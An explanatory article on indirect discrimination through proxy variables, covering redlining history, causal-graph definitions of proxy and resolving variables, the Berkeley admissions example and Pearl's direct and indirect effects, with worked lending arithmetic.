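# Indirect Discrimination Through Proxy Variables: Causal Definitions, Legal Tests and Evidence

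## How a neutral-looking feature carries a protected attribute into a decision

A proxy is a fact about a person that stands in for a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex that law or ethics restricts using in decisions. A postcode can stand in for race, and a first name can stand in for sex. A lender that doesn't record race may therefore still reject one racial group more often than another because it uses postcodes. Lawyers, statisticians and computer scientists have offered many conflicting definitions of when such a decision is discriminatory. The definitions differ mainly in how they treat the link from the attribute to the neutral-looking fact and the link from that fact to the decision.

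### Redlining

The usual example is redlining. Federal Reserve History's *Redlining* defines it as denying people credit because of where they live, even when they personally qualify for a loan. In the United States, the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages, redlined from its first year, 1934. Its staff considered loans economically unsound in any neighbourhood where Black people lived or might come to live, because they thought house prices there might fall over the life of the mortgage. The FHA's 1938 underwriting manual warned of the "infiltration of inharmonious racial groups". Congress outlawed racially motivated redlining in 1968.

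Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2021), in *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, traced over 16,000 loans in three cities and matched the borrowers to census records. In Baltimore, the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insured loans for about 2 per cent of Black owner-occupants and about 8 per cent of White ones. They found one Black borrower with an FHA-insured loan among some 1,300 Black home owners in Greensboro, North Carolina, and none in Peoria, Illinois. The FHA's pattern of lending predated the colour-coded maps that popular accounts blame, and hardly changed after them. Another agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, made those maps, which shaded nearly every Black neighbourhood red. Eleven of the FHA's 25 Black borrowers in Baltimore lived in Morgan Park, a well-off, suburban-style neighbourhood whose covenants reserved it for Black residents.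 Black applicants could get loans in neighbourhoods like this, but hardly any existed.

Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment because of the protected attribute itself. Indirect discrimination is the use of a neutral rule that puts a group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. Historical redlining was mostly direct, because the FHA judged neighbourhoods by their residents' race. The Federal Reserve Board still classes redlining as "disparate treatment", the nearest US term for direct discrimination. A decision-maker can also deliberately use a neutral-looking feature as a cover. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) calls this "masking" and gives the example of an employer who sorts applicants by postal code in order to sort them by ethnicity. It says that unintentional discrimination of this kind is probably more common.

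The technical literature mostly uses a simplified version of historical redlining. In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016), the lender leaves out race and uses only the zip code, which closely tracks race in a segregated city. This version has some historical support. Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues estimate in *The HOLC Maps* that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4 to 20 percent of the concentration of Black households in the lowest-rated zones. If that estimate is right, unbiased mapmakers would have put most of those households in the same zones. The rest of this section uses the race-blind lender as its example.

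### Arrows and equations

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Let A be the protected attribute (race), X the feature the lender uses (a rating of the neighbourhood) and Y the decision (a credit score). *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) draws the use of race itself as a single arrow from race to loan, and redlining as a chain from race to zip code to loan, which has the form A → X → Y. The neighbourhood is a mediator, a variable on a causal path from the attribute to the decision. The part of the attribute's effect that passes through mediators is its indirect effect. An indirect effect is only a quantity, and a court that finds one may still hold that the rule is justified.

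The arrows into a variable represent a structural equation, which gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and random noise. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) treat these equations as assignments to carry out in order, drawing the noise and computing each variable's value, starting with those that have no causes in the graph. They also point out that different sets of equations can usually produce the same data. The arrows are therefore assumptions about how the data arose, and an analyst has to defend them on grounds other than the data.

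The equations let us distinguish observing a value from setting it. Observing X = x means selecting the people who live in an area with rating x. Intervening, written do(X = x), means replacing the equation for X with the constant x, which cuts every arrow into X. Suppose the lender's score also uses income, and that race affects income but neighbourhood does not. Among people who live in a low-rated area, the average score is low both because of the rating and because the people who tend to live there have lower incomes. If an auditor instead entered the low rating on everybody's application, incomes would stay the same and only the rating would lower the average. Tschantz (2022) explains in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* that observing one input gives information about the others, while setting it breaks that association. The difference between observing and setting disappears only when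 the auditor fixes all the inputs at once.

### The simplest model

Let A be 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a White one. We omit constants that are the same for everybody. The noise averages zero in both groups.

X = αA + noise

Y = λX

The number α is the difference in average neighbourhood rating between the groups. The number λ is the feature's weight, the change in the score for each extra point of rating. Putting the first equation into the second gives Y = λαA + λ × noise, so the group gap, the difference between the groups' average scores, is

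E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = λα.

If Black applicants live in areas rated 10 points lower on average (α = −10) and each rating point adds two points to the score (λ = 2), the gap is −20 points. Nothing in this graph causes A, so the gap is also the causal effect of A on Y.

The noise doesn't change the average gap in scores, but it strongly affects who is approved. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 rating points, and the lender approves everyone above the average White score. Then half of White applicants and about 16 per cent of Black applicants are approved. With a standard deviation of 100, the average score gap is still −20 points, but the approval rates are 50 and 46 per cent, and the rating is almost useless for guessing an applicant's race. The size of the score gap is therefore different from how accurately the feature reveals the protected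 attribute, though the two are easily confused.

In this model, the gap λα vanishes only if α = 0, because neighbourhood does not depend on race, as in a city without segregation, or if λ = 0, because the lender gives neighbourhood no weight. In a larger model, something else may offset the gap. If the score also includes a second feature, Z = γA + noise, so that Y = λX + μZ, the gap becomes λα + μγ. With γ = 5 and μ = 4, the second term is +20, which cancels the first term of −20. The two groups then have equal average scores, but a Black applicant in a low-rated area who lacks the compensating advantage still loses points for the neighbourhood.

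Kilbertus and colleagues use a different offset, which cancels the proxy's influence instead of the attribute's. If the second feature also depends on the neighbourhood, so that Z = γA + βX + noise, then raising X by one point from outside changes the score by λ directly and by μβ through Z. If the lender chooses λ = −μβ, the two effects cancel, and the score reduces to μ(Z − βX), which equals μγA plus noise. Neighbourhood then has no overall influence on the score, as their definition of "no proxy discrimination" requires. But a group gap of μγ remains, because race still affects the score through Z by a route that bypasses the neighbourhood.

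### The same gap without the arrow

The same gap can arise without race causing neighbourhood, if both have a common cause, meaning a variable with arrows into both A and X. Families pass on a racial classification and, often, a place to live. Suppose some family circumstance C lowers the rating of a person's area by 20 points, and C holds for three-quarters of Black applicants and a quarter of White applicants. Average ratings are then 15 points below the baseline for Black applicants and 5 points below it for White applicants. The difference is −10, as before, and with λ = 2 the gap in scores is again −20. But there is no arrow from A to X, so intervening on A would leave the score unchanged.

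Tschantz gives the example of an employer who wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs and so might ask applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health causes both this willingness and low medical bills, so one can serve as a proxy for the other even though neither causes the other. Tschantz uses this example to argue against Kilbertus and colleagues, who count only causal descendants of the attribute as proxies. The objection seems right if what matters about a proxy is its usefulness for sorting people.

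An average gap cannot show which graph is correct, and *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) makes the general point that statistical measures alone cannot distinguish such mechanisms, however much data there is. Yet whether the gap counts as discrimination may depend on which graph is correct. In the chain, an applicant's race puts that applicant at a disadvantage, for instance because estate agents steer Black buyers away from highly rated areas, and the lender's score carries the disadvantage into the loan decision. Ending the steering would close the gap. Under a common cause, the applicant's own race has no effect at any step, and fair treatment in today's housing market would leave the gap unchanged. Anyone who defines discrimination as an effect of the attribute will therefore find it only in the chain, while anyone concerned with the group's disadvantage will see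 the same 20-point gap in both cases.

Even so, a common cause does not rule out discrimination. If C is the refusal of FHA insurance to a person's grandparents because they were Black, the missing arrow from A to X only means that the discrimination happened two generations earlier. Whether a lender today may rely on the effects of that discrimination is a moral and legal question that can't be settled from the graph.

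### Why leaving the attribute out is not enough

The most obvious safeguard is unawareness: take the protected attribute out of the rule's inputs and do nothing more. Suppose the lender had been using race as well, with Y = λX + κA. The gap was then λα + κ. Deleting A removes κ and leaves λα. In the simple model κ was zero from the start, so unawareness has nothing to remove and the 20 points stay. (If the lender also refits the rule to data without A, the weight λ can grow.)

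*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank that trains a system on twenty years of loans to predict who will have trouble repaying. The records contain nothing about skin colour, and the system uses postcode as a predictor. Researchers use the term "redundant encodings" when other data already contain information about group membership. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, lists zip codes, surnames and occupations as features that can carry this information.

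How well the rest of the data predicts a protected attribute varies between datasets. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict the protected attribute from everything else in several standard datasets. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For sex in Adult, a dataset about incomes, the AUC was 0.93, so deleting the sex column conceals very little. For ethnicity in Compas, a dataset about reoffending, it was 0.69.

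*Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* notes that removing both race and zip code from the data used for a loan decision discards any relevant information in the zip code that is unrelated to race, and that race may still affect the decision through other features.

### The other kind of "proxy"

Many writers also use "proxy" for a stand-in for the true outcome, T, which causes confusion. A parole board would like to predict who will reoffend, but its records show only who was caught and convicted, so reconviction stands in for T. Tschantz sets this use aside as a different subject. A stand-in for T is the target that the rule learns to predict, whereas a proxy for the protected attribute, A, is one of its inputs, so their faults differ. If police patrol poorer neighbourhoods more heavily, arrest records overstate crime there relative to other places, and a rule that predicts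 arrests perfectly will reproduce the error.

Biased labels and proxy features make each other worse, as Ceccon and colleagues showed by experiment. In the training data, they changed good outcomes to bad ones for people in the disadvantaged group, then trained models without the protected attribute. They tested the models on unaltered data and compared how often people with good true outcomes in each group got a favourable prediction. In the Adult dataset, where the other features reveal sex well, changing all of the women's good outcomes widened the gap between men and women from 8 to 55 percentage points. In Compas, where the other features reveal ethnicity poorly, the gap went from 17 to 15 points, which was not a significant change. A model can learn a prejudice against a group only to the extent that its inputs reveal who belongs to it. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the most revealing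 features one by one, the corrupted labels did less harm.

A lending model can have both faults. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) considers a model trained on the past decisions of loan officers who refused applicants from a certain neighbourhood because of its residents' race. Past approval is then a poor measure of creditworthiness, and the model learns the officers' discrimination through neighbourhood, which acts as a proxy for race.

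### Where the definitions part

People who agree on how to calculate λα can still disagree about whether the lender discriminates, partly because they differ on which causal paths from attribute to decision are acceptable. Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish two viewpoints. On the sceptical view, every path is suspect unless it runs through a variable that makes it acceptable. On the benevolent view, every path is acceptable unless it runs through a proxy. If nobody has classified neighbourhood as either kind of variable, the redlining chain is suspect on the sceptical view and acceptable on the benevolent one.

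The strength of a feature's association with a protected attribute varies, which makes it hard to decide when the feature counts as a proxy. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) compares three banks: one uses race, one uses zip codes in place of race, and one uses only a selection of zip codes that have no association with race. Few people would say the third bank uses a proxy. Real features fall somewhere between the zip codes used by the second bank and those used by the third, and Sharma reports that lenders who sort their variables into low, medium and high risk have no agreed threshold for doing so.

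A neighbourhood rating may really help to predict repayment. If so, the lender has a business reason to give it some weight, λ, and the dispute is over how much. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) suggests putting the protected attribute back into the regression and checking whether the rating's coefficient changes. If λ fell from 2 to 1.5, the lender would have to explain the extra 0.5, which accounts for 5 points of the gap. The other 15 points would remain, and under some definitions they are also discriminatory.

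## Which causal paths from the attribute to the decision are allowed

Kilbertus and colleagues judge a causal path from the attribute to the decision by labelling the variables on it. A resolving variable is one the attribute influences in a way "that we accept as non-discriminatory". A proxy, in their sense, is a variable that the attribute influences and that the analyst thinks should not affect the decision. An analyst who takes the sceptical view described earlier checks each path for a resolving variable, while one who takes the benevolent view checks for a proxy.

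### Department choice at Berkeley

The usual example of a resolving variable comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted about 44 per cent of the 8,442 men who applied and 35 per cent of the 4,321 women, a difference far too large to be chance. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, who published the figures in 1975, then looked at the departments one by one. These are the six largest:

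| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |

Together, these departments admitted 45 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, yet four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men. Just over half of the men applied to A or B, which were easy to get into, compared with 7 per cent of the women. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, averaged the departments' admission rates for each sex, weighting each department by its share of all applicants, men and women combined. The averages were 39 per cent for men and 43 per cent for women.

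In a causal graph of these admissions, one path runs directly from sex to the decision and another runs through department choice. If department choice is a resolving variable, only the direct path matters, and the weighted averages suggest that it slightly favoured women. This reading also assumes that department choice and admission have no hidden common cause. Suppose state residents prefer certain departments and are also more likely to be admitted. The men and women who apply to the same department may then differ in where they live, and a comparison within departments will mix the effects of sex and residence.

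Equal overall rates can also mislead. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) describes a hypothetical automated system that fires teachers at the same rate, 5.8 per cent, whether their classes started the year weak or strong. But in richer areas, it fires 25 per cent of teachers with weak classes and under 7 per cent of those with strong ones. The overall rates hide this difference because few classes in those areas are weak. If every teacher had a weak class, the system would fire 13 per cent of them, compared with 4.4 per cent if every teacher had a strong class.

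Splitting the data by area is right in this case because area is a common cause of class level and firing. Department choice at Berkeley is a mediator, so splitting by department removes a path by which sex affected admission. The arithmetic is the same in both examples, but splitting the Berkeley data is right only if we judge that path to be allowed.

### The definitions

A directed path follows the arrows from one variable to another. A decision exhibits *unresolved discrimination* if a directed path from the attribute reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. It exhibits *potential proxy discrimination* if a directed path from the attribute reaches it through a proxy.

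| Path | Unresolved discrimination | Potential proxy discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| A → X → Y, X a proxy | yes | yes |
| A → X → Y, X resolving | no | no |
| A → X → Y, X unlabelled | yes | no |
| A → Y | yes | no |

A lender who openly uses race can fail the benevolent test, despite what the last row suggests, if the analyst labels the race box on a form as a proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues separate race as an underlying concept from the signs of it that a decision-maker can observe, such as a name, a person's appearance or the languages spoken at home. On that reading, a ticked box is also only a measurement of race.

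If the analyst accepts no variable as resolving, the sceptical view forbids every directed path from A to Y. This resembles demographic parity, which requires decisions to be statistically independent of the attribute, but a score can meet the sceptical condition and still violate demographic parity. In the earlier example where a family circumstance influenced both race and neighbourhood, the groups' scores differed by 20 points although no path led from race to the score.

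If the true outcome T is the only resolving variable, the result resembles *equalized odds*. Equalized odds requires decisions to be independent of the attribute among people with the same true outcome, such as all those who would repay.

Potential proxy discrimination depends only on which arrows exist. The influences along two paths may cancel, so Kilbertus and colleagues add a definition that measures the proxy's overall influence. A rule exhibits no *proxy discrimination* if, for all values p and p′,

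P(Y | do(P = p)) = P(Y | do(P = p′)).

The P outside the brackets means probability, and the P inside is the proxy. Setting everybody's neighbourhood rating to 3, for example, must produce the same distribution of scores as setting it to 8.

### One set of data, two verdicts

An observational criterion is a test that uses only the joint distribution of the recorded variables, meaning how often each combination of values occurs. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no such criterion can determine in general whether the most accurate score exhibits unresolved discrimination, even when everyone agrees on the resolving variables. Their proof uses two imaginary worlds from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) that have different causal graphs but generate identical data.

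Let A be 1 or −1, with equal numbers of people in each group, and let T be 1 for people who repay and −1 for people who default. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and σ(2) is about 0.88.

In the income world, group membership affects income, X₁, and income alone determines the chance of repayment, which is σ(2X₁). On the scale used for income, 88 per cent of group 1 are spread around 2, 88 per cent of group −1 are spread around −2, and the rest of both groups are spread around 0. The best score is income itself, so Y = X₁.

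In the profiling world, group membership affects repayment directly, and 88 per cent of group 1 repay, compared with 12 per cent of group −1. A financial record measures repayment behaviour imperfectly (X₂ = T + noise), so the lender predicts better by also using group membership. The best score is Y = A + X₂.

Both datasets have the same columns if we define X₂ as X₁ − A in the income world and X₁ as A + X₂ in the profiling world. The numbers then match exactly. In the profiling world, members of group 1 who repay have records around 1, so their X₁ is around 2, and those who default have records around −1, so their X₁ is around 0. Since 88 per cent repay, X₁ has the same distribution as in the income world. The chance of repayment at a given X₁ is also the same in both worlds and both groups. At X₁ = 0.5, for example, it is σ(1), or about 0.73.

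Now suppose everyone accepts X₁ as a resolving variable. In the income world, the attribute affects the score only through X₁, so there is no unresolved discrimination. In the profiling world, the lender builds the score from A and X₂, so the attribute affects the score through paths that bypass X₁, and there is unresolved discrimination. The data are identical in both worlds, so no statistic calculated from them can distinguish the two cases.

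Equalized odds does not distinguish the two worlds either, because the best score that satisfies it is X₂ in both. A lender in the profiling world gets this score by no longer using group membership and relying on the financial record. A lender in the income world has to start using group membership, by subtracting A from income, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination".

The theorem shows only that data are insufficient in some cases. Different graphs usually produce different patterns in the data. In the profiling world, A directly causes T, yet A gives no further information about T once X₁ is known, because the coefficients happen to balance exactly. Statisticians often assume that such coincidences don't occur, an assumption called faithfulness, and the data are then sometimes enough to determine whether there is unresolved discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues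 answer that exact balances arise naturally when people design predictors. This is convincing for a score whose weights somebody chose, but less convincing for a feature like income.

In practice, inferring the graph from data is unreliable even without an exact balance. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) ran three causal discovery procedures on the Adult income dataset, and paths that matter for fairness were present, absent or undetermined depending on the procedure.

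### Cancelling a proxy's influence

Once the graph is drawn and labelled, a lender can try to build a rule that passes. Suppose the analyst labels the neighbourhood rating, P, a proxy. The lender also uses a measure of credit history, X, which depends on race and on neighbourhood, perhaps because some areas have few banks. To keep the numbers positive, let A now be 1 for White applicants and 0 for Black applicants.

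P = α_P·A + noise

X = α_X·A + βP + noise

Y = λ_P·P + λ_X·X

If λ_P = −λ_X·β, the neighbourhood's direct effect on the score cancels its effect through credit history, as in the earlier case of two offsetting effects. The rule is then Y = λ_X(X − βP), and the lender can still choose λ_X so that the score predicts repayment as well as possible.

With β = 0.5, λ_X = 2 and α_X = 3, the constraint gives λ_P = −1, and the rule is Y = 2(X − 0.5P). Substituting for X gives Y = 6A + noise. The rule passes the proxy test, but White applicants still score 6 points higher on average because of the direct path from race to credit history, which the benevolent view allows.

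A rule can pass the test and still use the neighbourhood rating. Take two applicants whose credit history is 10, one in an area rated 8 and the other in an area rated 4. They score 12 and 16. The second applicant scores higher for building the same history in worse surroundings. If the lender used 2X without the rating, each extra rating point would still add a point to the score by improving credit history. Leaving a proxy out is enough to pass the test only when the proxy does not influence any of the features the rule uses.

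The next table compares four rules, with α_P = 4, so that White applicants live in areas rated 4 points higher on average.

| Rule | Change in score if the rating is set one point higher | Group gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2X | +1 | 10 |
| 2X − P | 0 | 6 |
| 2X − 2P | −1 | 2 |
| 2X − 2.5P | −1.5 | 0 |

Any rule that uses the neighbourhood rating to close the gap fails the proxy test, because living in a better area then lowers the score overall. The repair can even create a gap. If White applicants lived in areas rated 6 points *lower*, the two groups would have equal average credit histories. The rule 2X would then produce no gap, but the repaired rule would produce a gap of 6.

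An analyst could arrive at 2X − 2P by a natural mistake. The repair needs β, the effect of neighbourhood on credit history, and the obvious way to estimate it is to regress X on P. But race influences both. If the groups are of equal size and the noise in P has variance 2, the covariance of A and P is 1 and the variance of P is 6, so the regression slope is

0.5 + 3 × 1/6 = 1.

Half of this slope arises because highly rated areas have more White residents, whose credit histories are better for other reasons. Subtracting the regression's prediction therefore removes some of race's influence as well as the neighbourhood's. E[X | P] differs from E[X | do(P)], and they are equal here only if race does not affect P or does not affect X directly.

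If the lender has recorded race, regressing X on P and A together gives the correct 0.5 in this model. A hidden common cause of neighbourhood and credit history, such as parental wealth, would bias that estimate too. In the later thesis *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, Kilbertus (2021) warns that a classifier built to be fair under an assumed graph will be unfair in use if the graph is wrong, and develops tools to calculate how unfair it becomes as hidden common causes grow stronger.

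Kilbertus and colleagues also define *individual* proxy discrimination, which compares people with the same X and different values of P. The repaired rule fails this test, as the applicants who scored 12 and 16 show. To pass it, the lender must set λ_P to zero, but that restores the rule 2X, which fails the original test. As long as neighbourhood affects credit history, no rule of this form that uses credit history can pass both tests.

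### Why the sceptical repair needs the attribute

Suppose the analyst instead labels the neighbourhood rating a resolving variable. Under the sceptical view, race may then affect the score through the neighbourhood rating, including through the rating's effect on credit history, but not through the path from race to credit history that bypasses the rating.

We can isolate that route by imagining that everyone gets a neighbourhood rating drawn at random from the whole population, which cuts the arrow from race to neighbourhood. The remaining effect of race on the score is λ_X·α_X, or 6 points in the example. If the rule cannot use race, the obvious way to remove these 6 points is to set λ_X to zero and give up credit history. The lender then also loses the part of credit history that comes through neighbourhood, which the sceptic accepts, and the part that has nothing to do with race.

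If the rule can use race, the lender can add a term λ_A·A with λ_A = −λ_X·α_X = −6. This takes 6 points from each White applicant and keeps credit history in the rule. With λ_P = 1, the group gap falls from 14 points to 8, and the remaining gap passes entirely through neighbourhood. This repair requires race as an input, which unawareness removes, and a lender who adopted it would be scoring people differently by race.

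The benevolent analyst and the sceptic agree on every arrow and coefficient and differ only in how they label neighbourhood. The sceptic labelled it resolving, and so keeps its influence and cancels the rest. The benevolent analyst cancels only the influence of neighbourhood.

### Who chooses the labels

Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, writing that a proxy is "a priori nothing more than a descendant" of the attribute that the analyst chooses to label as a proxy. A descendant is any variable that a directed path from the attribute reaches. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) reads this as a possible distinction between descendants that it would be wrong to act on and all others. The graph cannot show which descendants are wrong to act on. Zanna and colleagues point out that education or neighbourhood can be a legitimate mediator in one account and a proxy for accumulated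 disadvantage in another. Better data may show which way an arrow points, but may not resolve a disagreement about whether the path is acceptable.

The path through department choice at Berkeley is open to dispute. Bickel and colleagues concluded that women had been "shunted by their socialization and education" towards crowded fields, which places the cause outside the admissions committees. But the same graph and figures would also fit a university whose departments discouraged women through hostile advertising or had a reputation for treating them badly. The path through department choice would then include the university's own discrimination. An administration could also cut the budgets of the departments that women preferred, and a graph of individual applicants would have no variable for that policy.

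Calling a variable "resolving" is easier to defend when the purpose of a decision determines what is relevant. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) describes a framework for educational tests in which ability is the resolving variable. If two groups differ in mathematical ability, a difference in their answers to a mathematics question is permissible to the extent that it comes from ability. A direct path from group to answer is unfair. Such a path might exist if the question's wording were harder for one group than for another at the same level of ability. This framework works well for judging the question, but it doesn't settle whether a university should admit people on their current ability when schools have taught the groups unequally.

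Labels on variables are also coarse, because the same variable can carry both acceptable and unacceptable influences. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller treatment would judge each path separately, by its path-specific effect, but they consider this tedious in practice.

Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, assign the choice to a regulator. A bank would ask the regulator to declare certain inputs, such as salary, "allowed" (their term for resolving) and would have to show a business necessity, for instance that without salary it would decide so badly that it would stop lending. In an example they borrow, a state government hiring budget analysts prefers graduates of prestigious universities, who have done best in the past, and the preference disadvantages African American applicants. They do not say whether university rank should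 be allowed, but they expect disputes over such choices and suggest that people who lose by one might challenge it in court.

Allowing a variable by name also makes evasion possible. In another of their examples, a bank has permission to use salary and to convert foreign salaries into its own units. During the conversion, it changes the last digit to 0 for men and 1 for women, so 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321. The bank can then decide entirely by sex while using only an allowed input. A regulator who sees how the bank computes its inputs can catch this. But even when the salary figure is unaltered, permission to use it doesn't limit how much weight the bank can give it.

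### Proxies that the attribute does not cause

Chockler and Halpern also object to the requirement that a proxy be a descendant of the attribute. The religion of an applicant's parents is an excellent predictor of the applicant's own religion, but it is a cause rather than an effect. Under that requirement, a bank that used the parents' religion would not be using a proxy. Tschantz makes a similar point with a shopping-cart example.

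This objection defeats potential proxy discrimination, which requires a path from the attribute through the proxy. It is much weaker against the test based on do(P = p), whose equation doesn't mention the attribute. An analyst can label the parents' religion a proxy and ask whether setting it to different values changes the decision. To allow this, Kilbertus and colleagues would only have to drop the condition that proxies are descendants of the attribute.

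Their other objection concerns whose graph the analyst uses. A bank's system might learn from social media which religious holidays an applicant celebrates. Religion influences which holidays people celebrate, but the bank's model treats the holidays as a separate input that stays the same when the recorded religion is changed. An auditor who experiments only on the bank's software will therefore miss the connection. Kilbertus and colleagues avoid the problem if their graph describes the world, but somebody has to know to include the arrow from religion to holidays. With less obvious features, even the designers may not know that such an arrow belongs in the graph.

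Chockler and Halpern therefore look for proxies by statistical association. They require that the inputs the regulator has not allowed reveal almost nothing about the protected attribute beyond what the allowed inputs reveal. This requirement also covers combinations of inputs. If pet ownership is equally common among men and women but is associated with high salaries only among men, it reveals nothing about sex by itself but reveals something when combined with salary.

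The regulator then runs a causal check for each applicant by changing the protected attribute, holding the allowed inputs fixed, and letting the other inputs change according to the bank's data rules. The decision must stay the same for every applicant, not just on average.

Under this check, allowing an input can make a fair system unfair. In one example, men have high salaries and high impulsivity, and women have low salaries and low impulsivity. The bank approves anyone who has a high salary or low impulsivity, so it approves everyone. With no allowed inputs, the system is fair, because changing a woman into a man raises both her salary and her impulsivity, and the bank still approves. If the regulator allows salary, the check keeps a woman's salary low but raises her impulsivity to the male level, and the bank refuses her.

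This cannot happen under Kilbertus and colleagues' definition of unresolved discrimination, because adding a resolving variable can only block more paths. But under their definition the bank discriminates from the start, even though the bank approves everyone, because sex reaches the decision through both salary and impulsivity. The bank still discriminates after the regulator allows salary, because the path through impulsivity remains.

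## Measuring the effect that passes through the feature

After labelling a path as allowed or forbidden, we still need to measure how much of a group gap passes along it. In the simplest linear model, the indirect effect is λα, the feature's weight times its dependence on the attribute. Many decisions don't follow a linear rule, so we need a definition that works without coefficients. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) provides one using counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if some variable had been different.

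### Natural direct and indirect effects

Let A again be 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a White one. Y(a, X(a′)) is the decision an applicant would receive if the lender treated the applicant's race as a, while the neighbourhood was whatever it would have been if the applicant's race were a′. This is a nested counterfactual, because it contains another one, X(a′). It assumes that we can meaningfully imagine a person's race being different, which some writers dispute. Pearl defines two effects:

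natural direct effect = E[Y(1, X(0))] − E[Y(0, X(0))]

natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, X(1))] − E[Y(0, X(0))]

The direct effect is the change in outcomes when the lender switches from treating everybody as White to treating them as Black, while they all live where they would have lived as White applicants. The indirect effect is the change in outcomes when everybody moves from where they would have lived as White applicants to where they would have lived as Black applicants, while the lender treats them all as White. Pearl modelled the direct effect on a 1996 ruling in which a US appeals court asked whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

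Suppose a neighbourhood is either highly rated (X = 1) or not (X = 0), and 70 per cent of White applicants and 40 per cent of Black applicants live in highly rated ones. The lender approves 80 per cent of applicants from highly rated areas and 30 per cent of the rest, whatever their race. It therefore approves 65 per cent of White applicants and 50 per cent of Black applicants. If there are no common causes, the direct effect is 0, because applicants from the same kind of area have the same chance. The indirect effect is

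(0.4 − 0.7) × (80 − 30) = −15 points.

The first bracket is the difference between the groups in the feature, and the second is the feature's weight, so this is λα again.

Pearl suggests a practical use for the indirect effect. If a law forbids employers to ask about sex, and nothing else reveals it, any remaining preference for one sex is the indirect effect. A regulator could therefore estimate in advance how large a gap would remain if employers did not know applicants' sex.

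In a linear model, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but in general they don't. Suppose the lender approves only 60 per cent of Black applicants from highly rated areas, and nothing else changes. The direct effect is now 0.7 × (−20) = −14 points and the indirect effect is still −15, so they sum to −29. But the lender approves 42 per cent of Black applicants overall, so the total effect is −23. The total effect is smaller in size than the sum because the new penalty applies only in highly rated areas, where fewer Black applicants live.

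Pearl's general rule is that the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the *reverse* change. Here the reverse change is treating Black applicants as White without changing where they live, which would raise their approval rate by 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, so the total effect is −15 − 8 = −23 points. If we instead calculate the indirect effect from the approval rates the lender gives Black applicants, it is −0.3 × 30 = −9 points. Neighbourhood therefore accounts for either 15 or 9 of the 23 points, depending on which group's approval rates we use. The remaining 8 or 14 points come from treating applicants differently by race, so a lender accused of direct discrimination would presumably prefer to attribute 15 points to neighbourhood.

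### Effects that cancel

If the lender that ignores race in the earlier example started adding 15 percentage points to every Black applicant's chance of approval, it would approve 95 per cent of Black applicants from highly rated areas and 45 per cent of the others. That is 65 per cent overall, the same as for White applicants. The direct effect would be +15 points and the indirect effect would still be −15, so the total effect would be zero. An auditor who compared only the overall approval rates would detect neither the direct nor the indirect effect.

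A lender might add the 15 points deliberately, as compensation. Zhang and Bareinboim model affirmative action this way in *Fairness in Decision-Making* (2018). They call a compensating direct effect "narrowly tailored", a phrase from US constitutional law, if it is no larger than the gap it offsets. Here, any bonus up to 15 points would qualify.

The direct and indirect effects can have the same sign while the total is zero. In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, the observed gap was under 1 percentage point, yet both effects were about −80 points. This can happen if a rule favors particular combinations of attribute and mediator, so that changing either one alone sharply lowers a person's chances but changing both does not. Plečko and Bareinboim prove a related result, that forcing a model's group gap to zero during training is almost never enough to give the causal effects their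 intended values.

Averages can also hide the harm done through each path. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) describes a population in which a treatment hurts half the people directly and helps them indirectly, and does the reverse for the other half. Each path harms half the population, but the average direct and indirect effects are both zero and nobody is worse off overall.

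### Splitting an observed gap

Pearl's two effects don't include a gap that comes from a common cause of the attribute and the decision. Zhang and Bareinboim therefore split the observed gap into spurious, indirect and direct parts. Let Y(0) be the decision a person would receive if they were White and lived wherever they would then live, and let P be the probability of approval.

SE = P(Y(0) | A = 1) − P(Y | A = 0)

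IE = P(Y(0, X(1)) | A = 1) − P(Y(0) | A = 1)

DE = P(Y(0, X(1)) | A = 1) − P(Y | A = 1)

observed gap = SE + IE − DE

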